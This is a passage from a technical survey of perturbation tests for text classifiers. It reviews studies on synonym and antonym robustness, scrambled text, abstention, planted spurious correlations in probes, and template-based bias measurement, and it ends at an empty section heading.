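With SAFER, BERT's accuracy hardly changed and synonym swaps fooled it far less often, but the antonym search succeeded on about 6% more of the texts. For RoBERTa, the increase was 11 points. A developer who measured only accuracy and stability under synonyms would have seen a clear improvement in BERT. One would expect this trade-off if the distance between word vectors, which SAFER uses to choose synonyms, is misaligned with the true labels.

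The same trade-off appeared in BERT models for three other datasets. On Quora question pairs, SAFER cut the synonym search's success rate from 21.2% to 4.8% but raised the antonym search's from 44.9% to 50.1%.

Training for stability under synonyms does not always make a classifier less sensitive to antonyms, although the strongest version in this experiment did. A2T, a more conventional form of adversarial training, trains the model on synonym swaps that have changed its output. On MNLI, it lowered the success rate of the synonym search by 11 to 15 points but changed the antonym rate by only about a point in either direction. On the Quora pairs, it even lowered BERT's antonym rate from 44.9% to 36.3%.

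Results also depend on the type of label-changing edit. When Chen and colleagues added or removed "not" instead of swapping in an antonym, they found a trade-off on the Quora pairs but no significant one on MNLI.

The experiment's main weakness is that replacing a word with its antonym does not always change the true label. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out pairs labelled neutral, and they say that antonyms usually change the meaning, but they do not report how often the label changed. A search for swaps that keep the classifier's output the same will also tend to find antonyms that do not change the true label.

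Harmless antonyms could account for the whole increase in BERT. Suppose the search ended on a harmless antonym for 30% of texts. If the ordinary model kept its label on 80% of these and the SAFER model on 99%, the success rate would rise by 5.7 points, and every additional "success" would be a correct response. The same assumption would explain only about half of RoBERTa's increase. The Quora result is also harder to explain this way, because all the pairs started as duplicates. Changing "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" to "What's the sameness between analog and digital system?" makes the question clumsy, but it no longer means the same as the other question in the pair.

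### A contrastive remedy

Chen and colleagues then trained models on synonyms and antonyms together. For each text x, a program makes a version x_s with synonyms and a version x_a with an antonym. Their more successful method adds this term to the usual training loss:

λ × max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, m is a margin and λ is the term's weight. The term is zero when the antonym version is at least m farther from the original than the synonym version is. Unlike a loss that rewards only stability, it penalises a model that gives every text the same representation.

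With this training, the antonym search succeeded on 34.3% of texts for BERT and 33.0% for RoBERTa, well below the rates for ordinary training. However, the training provided less stability under synonyms than SAFER did. BERT's synonym rate was 25.7%, compared with 10.6% for SAFER and 36.6% for ordinary training.

Training and testing used the same kind of antonym swap, with antonyms from the same database, so the models may have learned to react to those word pairs rather than to changes in meaning. A test with negation, changed quantifiers or rewritten phrases would show which they learned, but Chen and colleagues ran their negation test only on models trained with SAFER. If some antonym swaps leave the correct label unchanged, the new training also teaches the model to separate texts that should get the same label.

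### Small changes to programming problems

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, asked whether newer language models distinguish noise from changes in meaning. Their task was code generation, not classification. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and edited them in three ways, up to ten times each:

- deleting part of the text,
- replacing an ordinary word with an obscure technical term,
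- swapping a word that determines the task, such as "max" for "min".

Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all current in mid-2025, wrote programs for the edited problems. The researchers ran each program on the tests for the *original* problem. If a program passed those tests despite a swap such as "max" to "min", they concluded that the model had ignored the edit.

After such swaps, 46% of programs still passed the original tests, so Ismailov and Asanova report that the models adapted in only 54% of cases. The true rate could be lower, because a program that fails the original tests may also be wrong for the edited problem, and the models failed 8% to 15% of the unedited problems. It could also be higher, because a program that passes may be correct if the edit did not change what the tests check. Nobody ran the programs on tests for the edited problems. The 54% also pools prompts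 with different numbers of swaps. After ten swaps, fewer than 30% of programs still passed for most of the models, so the models responded more often when more of the problem had changed.

The deletions have no clear expected result. Ismailov and Asanova report that 85% of programs passed even after the prompt had lost 90% of its text, and treat this as excessive stability. But they also describe each step as deleting 10% of the *remaining* words, which would leave about 35% of the text after ten steps. The prompt also still contained the name of the function to write. That name often describes the task, and using it to work out a damaged instruction is not a mistake. When they replaced it with a neutral name, the pass rate fell to 65%.

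The name also affected the results when word swaps changed the task. Without it, the share of programs that passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. A classifier's prompt can contain similar cues, such as the subject line "refund request" left in place after the tester has edited the message below it. The tester should edit the subject line too, or check whether the message really has a new label.

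The reasoning versions, which work through a problem before answering, did no better. When the edits used obscure terms, their programs passed the old tests 4 percentage points more often than the ordinary versions' programs did. In one problem about counting groups of characters, a model's explanation used the edited text's term, "morphemes", but its program still split the text at spaces.

Recent models respond to some label-changing edits in classification. When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender as a positive control, most answers to "Is this patient male?" changed too. That question is directly about the edited detail, but a reviewer has to notice missing details in a research paper without being prompted. When Li and colleagues removed essential technical details from papers, GPT-4o's average soundness score did not fall.

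### Shuffled and incoherent text

Edits that destroy a text's meaning are easier to automate because nobody has to supply a new label. Gupta and colleagues tested nine of them on RoBERTa. Some only reordered the words, while others dropped or replaced the half of the words that contributed least to the prediction. One used a translation program to produce sentences that contained phrases typical of a label but had no coherent meaning.

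On MNLI, RoBERTa kept its original label on 79.4% of pairs after the hypothesis was shuffled, 69.4% after the deletions and 57.0% after the incoherent translations. Chance agreement with three labels would be about 33%. A larger RoBERTa was no more sensitive to the edits, with an average agreement of 73.5% over all nine, compared with 71.7% for the standard model.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, compared the effect of shuffling across tasks. They used three BERT-family models and kept only examples that the model had labelled correctly, with equal numbers of each label. They shuffled one sentence in each example, or swapped two of its nouns. The table shows how many predictions stayed the same.

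| Task | Unchanged after shuffling | Unchanged after swapping two nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Does one text entail the other? (RTE) | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| Are the questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| Are the sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| Is the sentence positive? (SST-2) | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| Does the text answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4% | 94.3% |

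The grammar task is the exception. Shuffling a grammatical sentence changes its true label to "ungrammatical", while a shuffled ungrammatical sentence usually stays ungrammatical. A classifier that labels both kinds "ungrammatical" after shuffling keeps 50% of its original predictions, almost exactly what Pham and colleagues observed. The same models could therefore detect shuffling when their training task required it, which suggests that the other models ignored word order because their tasks rarely required it.

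The 83.2% result for the question pairs is strong evidence of a fault. A model can answer "not duplicate" when one question is scrambled, so its "not duplicate" labels should stay the same and its "duplicate" labels should change. To reach 83.2%, the model must have kept at least 66% of its "duplicate" labels, even if it kept every "not duplicate" label. In one example, Pham and colleagues shuffled all the words of one question, and a RoBERTa model still labelled the pair as duplicates.

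Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, report that for 98.7% of MNLI examples, at least one reordering of the words received the correct original label. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model that chose one of the three labels at random for each reordering would do the same for 98.3% of examples, given only ten reorderings of each. The average share of reorderings that keep the label is more informative, because it does not rise with the number tried.

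Deletion tests can have a similar problem if they use the model's output to choose which words to delete. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) introduced input reduction, which repeatedly removes an unimportant word as long as the model's prediction stays the same. This condition guarantees that the reduced text keeps its label, so the unchanged label alone isn't evidence of a fault. The evidence is that people were less accurate on the reduced texts than on the originals. A tester can avoid selecting for stability by deleting words without looking at the model's output.

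### When a scrambled text still has a label

Pham and colleagues expect a model that cannot reject a text to do no better than chance when the words are shuffled. This expectation is unreasonable for sentiment. In one of their examples, "the film 's performances are thrilling" becomes "'s thrilling film are performances the". The model labels both versions positive, as almost anyone would if they had to choose, so the unchanged label is not a fault.

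Their other results support this objection. In the sentiment data, the polarity of a single prominent word predicted the label of the whole sentence at least 60% of the time. Training RoBERTa to be more sensitive to word order improved its performance on most tasks but not on sentiment. Swapping two nouns left 97.8% of sentiment labels unchanged, but such a swap doesn't always change the correct label. For example, "the plot saves the acting" and "the acting saves the plot" are both favourable.

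Gupta and colleagues asked people to label the damaged texts for inference, but not for sentiment. Crowd workers tried to reconstruct 450 of the inference texts and gave the correct original label for 35%, compared with 77% for undamaged texts. This suggests that most of the information had gone. But the sample contained 50 texts from each of the nine edits, including ones that removed or replaced many words. People may have done much better on hypotheses that were only shuffled, which the combined figure would not show.

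Training a classifier on damaged text is another way to find out how much information survives the damage. When Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on shuffled sentences, it labelled 92.0% of normal sentiment sentences correctly, compared with 94.0% after ordinary training, so word order was almost unnecessary for this dataset. On MNLI, the model trained on shuffled text also reached about 97% of the usual accuracy. A model may be able to get most MNLI labels right from word overlap and other patterns in the dataset, so this result does not show that inference needs no word order.

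Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, applied this approach to scrambled letters. They sorted the letters of each word alphabetically, either all of them or all but the first and last, which turns "embedding" into "ebddeimng". Sorting makes some words identical, such as "form" and "from". But of the about 1.09 million distinct words in a collection of British English, only 1,372 became identical to another word when the first and last letters stayed in place, and 13,904 when all letters were sorted.

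When a scrambled word has more than one possible original, context usually reveals which was meant. Given the rest of the sentence in normal spelling, BERT chose the correct original about 97% of the time under both kinds of scrambling. It was much less accurate for some pairs, such as "spectre" and "sceptre".

Sperduti and Moreo then trained three small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia, with normal spelling, sorted inner letters or fully sorted letters. They trained each further on standard tasks, with these scores:

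| Task | Normal spelling | Inner letters sorted | All letters sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.847 | 0.785 | 0.858 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 0.771 | 0.707 | 0.754 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 0.195 | 0.106 | 0.072 |
| Average of eight tasks | 0.712 | 0.675 | 0.694 |

Sorting all the letters removes more information than sorting only the inner ones, yet it gave a higher average score, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the gaps. With four times as much training, the model with sorted inner letters reached an average of 0.709, almost the score the normal model had reached with less training.

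The experiment shows that most of the information needed for sentiment and inference is still present after scrambling. Words of up to three letters, including "not", stayed unscrambled in the training text. A classifier that keeps its label on letter-scrambled reviews may be using this information correctly, so the tester should not count the unchanged label as insensitivity. The experiment does not show that ordinary classifiers can use it. Each word always had the same scrambled spelling, so the models in the experiment could learn that spelling like any other, but an ordinary classifier has not been trained on the scrambled spellings it is tested on.

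### Measuring confidence and abstention

A tester can also check whether the classifier's output becomes less certain when damaged text contains too little information to label. The simplest measure is confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen label. Gupta and colleagues found that the nine edits lowered RoBERTa's average confidence only from 98.3% to 94.6% on MNLI, and from 99.8% to 99.1% on sentiment. High confidence in the sentiment of a shuffled review can be justified, but it is much harder to justify for inference pairs that people could label correctly only 35% of the time.

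Gupta and colleagues tried three calibration methods, which bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy on ordinary text, but all three left the agreement rates almost unchanged. A model can be well calibrated on ordinary text and still be overconfident on damaged text, because the calibration uses only ordinary text.

The classifier can also be allowed to abstain. Gupta and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. One rejects texts on which the model's confidence is below a threshold. Another trains the model to be uncertain on damaged texts, then applies a threshold. The third adds an "invalid" label and trains the model to use it. In each pair of figures below, the first is accuracy on normal text and the second is the share of damaged texts that the model rejected.

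| Method | Inference (MNLI) | Sentiment (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 87.3% / none | 94.0% / none |
| Confidence threshold | 83.4% / 58.0% | 90.4% / 35.8% |
| Training for uncertainty, then threshold | 86.1% / 89.2% | 92.7% / 95.4% |
| Extra "invalid" label | 85.4% / 97.1% | 92.8% / 96.4% |

With the extra label, the models caught nearly all the damaged texts, but their accuracy on normal text fell by 1 to 2 points. They had trained on the same nine types of edit, though Gupta and colleagues report that training on one type can also help with others. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) used the same idea and found that a model trained on MNLI also rejected shuffled text from ANLI, a harder inference dataset.

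For sentiment, a high rejection rate is not necessarily good. The model with the extra label rejected 96.4% of damaged sentences, presumably including many whose sentiment was still obvious. A shop that receives hurried or ungrammatical messages may prefer a classifier that classifies them as well as it can. To find out which damaged texts still have a clear sentiment, the tester can have people label them, with "cannot tell" as an option. The classifier should give the label that most people agree on, and abstain or report low confidence when most choose "cannot tell".

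## Experiments in which the classifier's reliance is known

In most perturbation tests, testers don't know in advance what the classifier relies on. If an occupation classifier's predictions stay the same when a tester swaps the genders in biographies, the classifier may ignore gender, or it may use a gender cue that the swap left in place. Researchers can separate these explanations by creating the reliance themselves. They correlate a nuisance attribute with the label in the training data, so that the attribute helps predict the label, and then check whether the test detects the classifier's reliance on it.

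### Planting a correlation

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) planted a marker that ordinary reviews don't contain. They gave each Amazon clothing review a random value Z, 0 or 1, and altered common words when Z was 1, for example by turning "the" into "thexxxxx". They then selected reviews so that Z matched the review's score (low or high) 30% of the time. A classifier that used only the marker and predicted the opposite of Z would be right on 70% of the selected reviews.

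Because a program added the marker, a program can also switch it without touching the rest of the text. Every such edit preserves the true label, so every flip is a fault. Veitch and colleagues call a classifier f counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had the value z.

They fine-tuned BERT with penalties that discouraged it from using Z. One penalty compared the scores for Z = 0 and Z = 1 among reviews with the same true label, and it reduced the flip rate to 1.4%. Another compared the scores across all reviews, but it never brought the flip rate below 2.8%, and it reduced accuracy. Z is correlated with the true label, so even a sound classifier's scores differ between the two groups overall, and the second penalty discourages this correct difference.

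Neither penalty requires edited texts, but a classifier can satisfy either one without being invariant to the marker. If switching the marker raised some scores and lowered others, the two groups could still have the same distribution of scores. Veitch and colleagues describe matching distributions as necessary but not sufficient for invariance, and they used the edits to check individual texts.

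The experimenter must also confirm that the classifier learned the planted cue. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), the cue was a pair of added tokens whose order gave the label. A model trained on data with the cue scored 100% on a synthetic test set, while a similar model trained only on the original data did no better than chance. The difference shows that the first model used the cue. The experiment evaluated methods that highlight influential words, but the same check works before a perturbation test.

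Planted cues can be unrealistically easy to find. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticises earlier studies that inserted names, pronouns or artificial tokens for covering only extreme cases. A test that detects an artificial token such as "thexxxxx" might miss a weaker cue in natural language.

### Two scores with the same accuracy

Klein planted correlations in natural text by choosing which texts to train on. His classifiers were probes. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a vector. Klein averaged these vectors over the text to get a single vector h, and trained probes of the form

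s(h) = w · z(h) + b

where z(h) is h after standardisation, and w and b are the weights and the constant that the probe learns. The language model itself does not change.

A toy case shows why a probe's accuracy does not reveal what it measures. Let the target T and the nuisance N each be 0 or 1, and compare the scores s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.4, the scores are:

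| T | N | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Both scores rank every text with T = 1 above every text with T = 0, so both have an AUC of 1. An edit that changes only N leaves s₁ unchanged but shifts s₂ by 0.4.

The flip rate would not detect this either. With a threshold of 0.7, changing N never flips a label under either score. Changing T moves both scores by exactly 1, so label-changing edits don't distinguish them either. Only the size of the score shift under a nuisance edit shows the difference.

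The reliance on N would matter in real text, where evidence for the target varies in strength. If a review's evidence of good service were 0.5 instead of 0 or 1, its s₂ score would be 0.5 with bad food and 0.9 with good food, and the label would depend on the food.

### Klein's four settings

Klein tested probes on two language models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in four combinations of target and nuisance.

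| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Nuisance edits | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Service sentiment | Food sentiment | 210 | 41% |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation | 1,427 | 58% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | First person | 1,083 | 68% |

The last column gives the share of edits that both of his language-model judges accepted. He also ran placebo edits for comparison.

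He set the training correlation with a parameter ρ, which is both the probability that N = 1 when T = 1 and the probability that N = 0 when T = 0. At ρ = 0.5, the nuisance is independent of the target. At ρ = 0.9, a probe could predict the target correctly 90% of the time from the nuisance alone. That is close to the natural rate in the biographies, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

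Klein fitted 70 standard probes for each setting and language model, varying the layer and the fitting method. He then selected the probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01. The table gives the range of nuisance sensitivity among these probes at ρ = 0.9. As before, a value of 1 means a shift as large as the one produced by changing the target class.

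| Target and nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.54–0.83 (9 probes) | 0.25–0.63 (8 probes) |
| Occupation, gender | 0.09–0.42 (65 probes) | 0.11–0.33 (61 probes) |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.11–0.22 (27 probes) | 0.06–0.25 (49 probes) |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.03–0.12 (45 probes) | 0.02–0.11 (60 probes) |

In three of the four settings, equally accurate probes differed up to several-fold in how far the edits shifted their scores. In the worst case, rewriting a review's comments about the food moved its "service" score 83% of the way to the other class. For negation, the ratio of the largest shift to the smallest was also large, but all the shifts were small.

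Equivalence was easy to establish for the biographies because nearly every probe was close to perfect. For the restaurant reviews, only eight or nine probes met the standard. Klein also used the same test texts to choose the best probe and to make the comparison, so he treats these equivalence results as descriptive.

Choosing the probe with the highest AUC would not have reliably avoided sensitivity to the nuisance. Among the competitive probes, the rank correlation between AUC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings and models.

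### Passing the label-changing test

The restaurant reviews also came with edits that changed only the service sentiment. Every probe with an AUC within 0.01 of the best responded fully to these edits, with average shifts of 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap between the classes. Their sensitivity to food edits ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

A tester who used only label-changing edits would therefore have approved all of them, including probes that responded almost as strongly to the food as to the service.

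The range from −0.10 to 0.89 pools both language models and all the training correlations, and its lower end comes from probes trained on decorrelated data. Among near-best probes trained at ρ = 0.9, food sensitivity ranged from 0.26 to 0.89. The service result is also based on only about 65 accepted edits. But the toy case shows that the problem does not depend on these particular reviews, because T and T + αN always respond equally to a change in T.

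### The effect of decorrelated training

When Klein trained at ρ = 0.5, most of the systematic reliance disappeared. Among near-best probes, the average shift under nuisance edits stayed within ±0.08 for the biographies and both Amazon settings. The texts, language models and fitting methods were otherwise the same, which suggests that the planted correlation was the main cause.

The two Amazon settings suggest that the probes picked up whichever correlation the training sample contained, even when the nuisance was not naturally related to the target. Writers refer to themselves in 66% of negative reviews and 68% of positive ones, so the first person is almost unrelated to sentiment. Negation appears in 64% of negative reviews but only 30% of positive ones. Yet at ρ = 0.9, the typical sensitivity was higher for the first person (0.12–0.17) than for negation (0.05–0.06).

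Decorrelated training was less effective for the restaurant reviews. Some Qwen probes still had a food sensitivity of up to 0.28, and individual scores moved even where the average shift was small. One likely reason is that the language models represent the two kinds of sentiment in similar ways. In Klein's data, the direction that separates good from bad service had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83 with the direction that separates good from bad food. (A cosine of 1 would mean that they were the same direction.)

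He reproduced this effect with artificial vectors. Even with decorrelated training, increasing the overlap between the two directions raised the standard probes' nuisance sensitivity by 0.83 to 0.87, while their AUC changed by at most 0.03. A developer who balances the training data therefore still needs to test the probe for nuisance sensitivity.

### Choosing a better probe without edits

A developer who has labels for the nuisance can detect part of this problem in the original texts. Klein calculated each probe's AUC using only the texts in which target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. A probe that relies on the usual correlation does badly on these.

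Choosing the probe with the highest value on this measure, rather than the highest overall AUC, reduced food sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 for Qwen and gender sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13. The average loss of AUC was at most 0.012. Klein also tried probes from which he had removed the directions that separate the nuisance values within each class. Including these probes among the candidates reduced the two sensitivities further, to 0.34 and 0.03.

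The measure needs no edits, so it also gives usable evidence from the comments about religious and sexual groups, where most of Klein's swaps had failed. When he trained toxicity probes at ρ = 0.9, the near-best ones more often than not gave a higher toxicity score to a harmless comment that mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people than to a toxic comment that mentioned neither.

But a probe can get a high value without measuring the target. On texts where T and N always disagree, a probe that outputs −N also ranks the texts perfectly by the target.

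### How far Klein's results reach

Klein examined one named nuisance at a time, so a service probe that ignores food could still rely on price or review length. He used only linear probes on two language models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the effect sizes may not apply to fine-tuned classifiers or larger models. The results also don't show whether the language model itself uses the information in the text that affects the probes' scores.

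Another weakness is the judges' limited agreement on which edits to accept, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.06 to 0.55. The lowest values were for placebo edits, where one judge was much stricter. For nuisance edits in the four main settings, kappa was between 0.18 and 0.55. The choice of filter mattered most for the restaurant reviews, where the near-best probes' sensitivity ranged from 0.41 to 1.15 on all edits and from 0.26 to 0.89 on accepted edits. The reliance is clear under both filters, but its exact size is uncertain.

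### Correlations that classifiers do not use

A classifier may not rely on an attribute even if the attribute correlates with a label in the training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied this in *UNMASK*, using correlations already present in the inference dataset MNLI. They had a language model propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for a text. They then used statistical tests to select ten patterns that were associated with a label, such as high word overlap with "entailment".

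GPT-4o then removed each pattern from examples while keeping the true label, and a second language model checked the edits. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six.

When the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no", the odds of the associated label were about 10 times higher, but neither model passed the threshold for this pattern. Testing a classifier is therefore a better way to find out whether it relies on a pattern than inferring this from a strong correlation between the pattern and a label.

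The test may also underestimate reliance. Suppose an edit removes "never" but leaves two sentences that plainly contradict each other. A classifier could still assign 99% probability to "contradiction" because of the remaining evidence, although it would have used "never" in a harder case. The test can overstate the contribution of any one pattern when a text contains several, because the edits usually remove them together.

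In two sentiment datasets, the same procedure found no reliance on any of the 13 word patterns it tested. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this result correct, because sentiment words express the label itself. BERT may still use these words, because an edit that keeps the sentiment has to leave or add some other expression of it, which BERT can use instead.

### How easily a classifier learns an edit

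If a classifier cannot detect a planted cue, a clean test result says nothing about the test. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, developed a measure of how easily a model learns to recognise an edit. It works as follows:

1. Give every text a random label, 0 or 1, so that its content cannot help to predict the label.
2. Apply the edit to a share p of the training texts labelled 1, and train the model.
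3. Test the model on texts labelled 1, once with the edit and once without it.

The difference is the edit's learnability:

learnability = accuracy with the edit − accuracy without the edit

A model that has fully learned the edit labels every edited text 1 and every unedited text 0. It is right on all the edited texts and wrong on all the unedited ones, so learnability is 1. A model that has not learned the edit at all has the same accuracy on both, so learnability is 0.

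The team tested eight edits, including keyboard slips, extra spaces and shuffled words, on four older models. They varied p from 0.001 to 1 and summarised learnability as the area under the curve, with p on a logarithmic scale. Every model learned every edit when p was 1, so the differences came from small values of p. On film reviews, replacing letters with similar-looking numbers had the highest average learnability (an area of 2.07), and changing the spacing had the lowest (1.36).

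They then trained the models normally, on unedited texts with the true labels, and measured how much each edit changed their accuracy. More learnable edits tended to reduce accuracy more. The rank correlation between learnability and robustness was −0.64 for film reviews, −0.82 for Yelp reviews and −0.70 for question pairs. Training on edited texts also helped more when the edits were more learnable.

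These correlations do not show that learnability causes the weakness, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. An edit that breaks many words into unfamiliar tokens could be both easy to recognise and damaging to the prediction. Each correlation covers only about 30 combinations of model and edit, many of which share a model or an edit.

Learnability does help with interpreting stability. For shuffled words, it was 0.59 in TextRNN, an older recurrent network, and between 1.60 and 1.77 in the three pretrained models. If TextRNN's labels stay the same when words are shuffled, part of the reason may be that the model barely detects word order.

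### When the test misses the reliance

The clearest false negative comes from Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*. They trained a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a learned weight for each word in a text, to predict occupations from online biographies. They then controlled its reliance on gender words by multiplying the weights of all listed gender words by a number w. At w = 1 the classifier is unchanged, and at w = 0 it ignores those words.

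They compared two measures, both based on the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier labels correctly:

group gap = share correct among women − share correct among men

swap gap = share correct with every biography made female − share correct with every biography made male

The group gap uses the original biographies, while the swap gap comes from a perturbation test. Both gaps generally grew as the gender weights increased, so the swap test detected reliance on the listed words. At w = 0, the swap gap was exactly zero for every occupation, because the two versions of each biography were identical to the classifier, but the group gap was still nonzero for most occupations.

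Other words can carry information about gender. If a biography mentions a sorority and the word is not on the list, the swap leaves it in place. The classifier can then treat the biographies of men and women differently and still pass the test perfectly.

A remaining group gap could have causes other than the classifier using such words to infer gender. The women's biographies in an occupation might describe different specialities or contain less evidence of the job. Reber and colleagues point out that, in general, comparing groups of existing texts mixes an attribute's effect with the effects of everything correlated with it, so the comparison can show a large effect even for a model that ignores the attribute. The experiment does show that a classifier with a swap gap of zero can still produce unequal results for the two groups.

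Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuned BERT and ALBERT models. For nearly all occupations, the swap gap was closer to zero than the group gap, and for a few, such as DJ and pastor, the two gaps had opposite signs. Adding gender-swapped copies to the training data reduced BERT's swap gap but did not effectively reduce its group gap. Klein's gender edits changed only pronouns, gendered nouns and first names, so they may also understate how much his occupation probes relied on gender-related cues.

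A test can also miss an attribute because nobody names it. *UNMASK* looks for patterns automatically, and in a dataset of online comments it recovered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had labelled, missing "male" and "female". It cannot find cues such as topic or writing style, because a short true-or-false program cannot express them.

Side effects of an edit can hide reliance as well. Klein's probes seemed only slightly sensitive to negation, with a typical shift of 0.05–0.06 at ρ = 0.9. But at ρ = 0.5, with no planted correlation to make the probes rely on negation, the same edits tended to move the scores in the opposite direction. Most of this opposite shift came from edits that removed a negation, which moved the scores by 0.06 to 0.07. Klein suggests that removing a negation often sharpened the opinion, as when "not good" becomes "bad". This would have cancelled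 part of the shift caused by reliance. Compared with the probes at ρ = 0.5, the planted correlation raised sensitivity by 0.09–0.11, almost twice the apparent amount.

Testers can check their own edits in the same way. They train one copy of the classifier on decorrelated data and another on data where the nuisance strongly predicts the label, then apply the same edits to both. If the second copy does much worse on texts where target and nuisance disagree, it has learned the correlation. If its scores still change no more under the edits than the first copy's, the edits are not altering the cue it relies on.

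## Whether results carry over to other wordings, training runs and real text

Even if a test can detect a planted correlation, its results may not hold when the tester rewords the sentences, retrains the classifier or uses real messages. Developers can also spoil a test suite by training on it, because the classifier may then learn the tests instead of the task.

### Reworded templates

Many fairness tests fill a template such as "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]" with male and female names or nouns, then compare the scores. One template can produce thousands of sentences, but they all share its wording. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, examined how much the measured bias depends on that wording. They reworded templates from earlier studies by hand, for example by changing the tense, substituting synonyms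 or making active sentences passive. A small group of experts voted on which rewordings to keep. The researchers then tested RoBERTa models on the original and reworded templates.

For sentiment, they started with seven templates. Six gave significantly more positive scores to sentences about men, and one showed no significant difference. Of 40 rewordings, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original template. That count overstates how much the bias changed, because nine of the 13 only lost statistical significance and three gained it, which can happen when the gap between scores barely changes. Only one rewording reversed the direction of the bias, and 28 of the 40 still favoured men.

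The inference results were less stable. The original benchmark had about two million sentence pairs, all from a single template. For example, one pair might have the premise "A doctor bought a car" and the hypothesis "A woman bought a car". The correct label is always "neutral". With the original template, the model's share of neutral answers was 11.4 percentage points lower for female words than for male ones. When Seshadri and colleagues made the sentences passive, the share was 17.5 points higher for female words. Averaged over the three rewordings, the gap was only 2.8 points because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out, but the standard deviation was 17.1 points.

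For toxicity, they added up the differences between each identity group's error rate and the overall rate, with separate totals for false positives (harmless sentences flagged as toxic) and false negatives (toxic sentences missed). After rewording, the false-positive total fell by 25% and the false-negative total rose by 127%. One template supplied about 72,000 of the 75,700 original sentences, so both totals mostly reflect that template and its variants.

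Seshadri and colleagues required only that the rewordings have a similar meaning, so not all of them were exact paraphrases. That matters less here than in an ordinary invariance test, because a change from "is" to "was" may justify a different score but not a different gap between men and women.

Adding more names to a template makes the estimate for that wording more precise but provides no evidence about other wordings. Testers should therefore write several templates for each behaviour and report the results for each one. To get a confidence interval that applies to new wordings, they can resample whole templates, just as they would resample whole texts when each text has many edits. BERT's failures on CheckList's negation tests may not carry over to other wordings either, because those tests also used template sentences.

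### Model rankings under a single edit

How models rank against each other can also depend on wording. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on each of several benchmarks, before and after applying one type of edit. The ranking changed in 63% of cases.

This figure counts any change in the order of six models, so one swap between neighbours is enough. If each of the five neighbouring pairs had an independent 18% chance of swapping places, the order would change about 63% of the time. Tran wrongly describes the figure as a reversal between two models, which would be much more alarming.

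Rank correlations are a better measure of how much the ranking changed. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82 for typing errors, about what you would get if one of the six models moved two places. The average was lowest, at 0.63, when the edit added line breaks before and after the question. With worked examples in the prompt, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.97.

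Rankings based on average scores were steadier. Romanou and colleagues report each model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks under 15 types of edit. Without worked examples in the prompt, nine of the 15 edits leave the order of the six models unchanged, and each of the other six swaps one pair of neighbouring models. Four of those six swaps are between two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, whose original scores were only 1.7 points apart. Of two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 stayed ahead of GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, under all 15 edits. A ranking on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about models with similar scores, but the ranking by average score changed little.

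Some of the changes may also be due to random variation between runs rather than the edits. Each model answered each version of a question only once, and Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this variation from the effect of wording.

The same limitation affects their split of the variation in results between question difficulty and wording. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if not, D the question and P the wording. Then

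Var(Y) = Var_D( E_P[Y | D] ) + E_D[ Var_P(Y | D) ]

The second term is the part due to wording. A question the model gets right in 8 of 10 wordings contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the average in that term, and one it always gets right contributes 0.

Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares depend on the chosen edits, and harsher edits would probably raise them. The questions tested knowledge and reasoning rather than text classification, although a prompted classifier also chooses from a fixed set of answers.

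### Training runs

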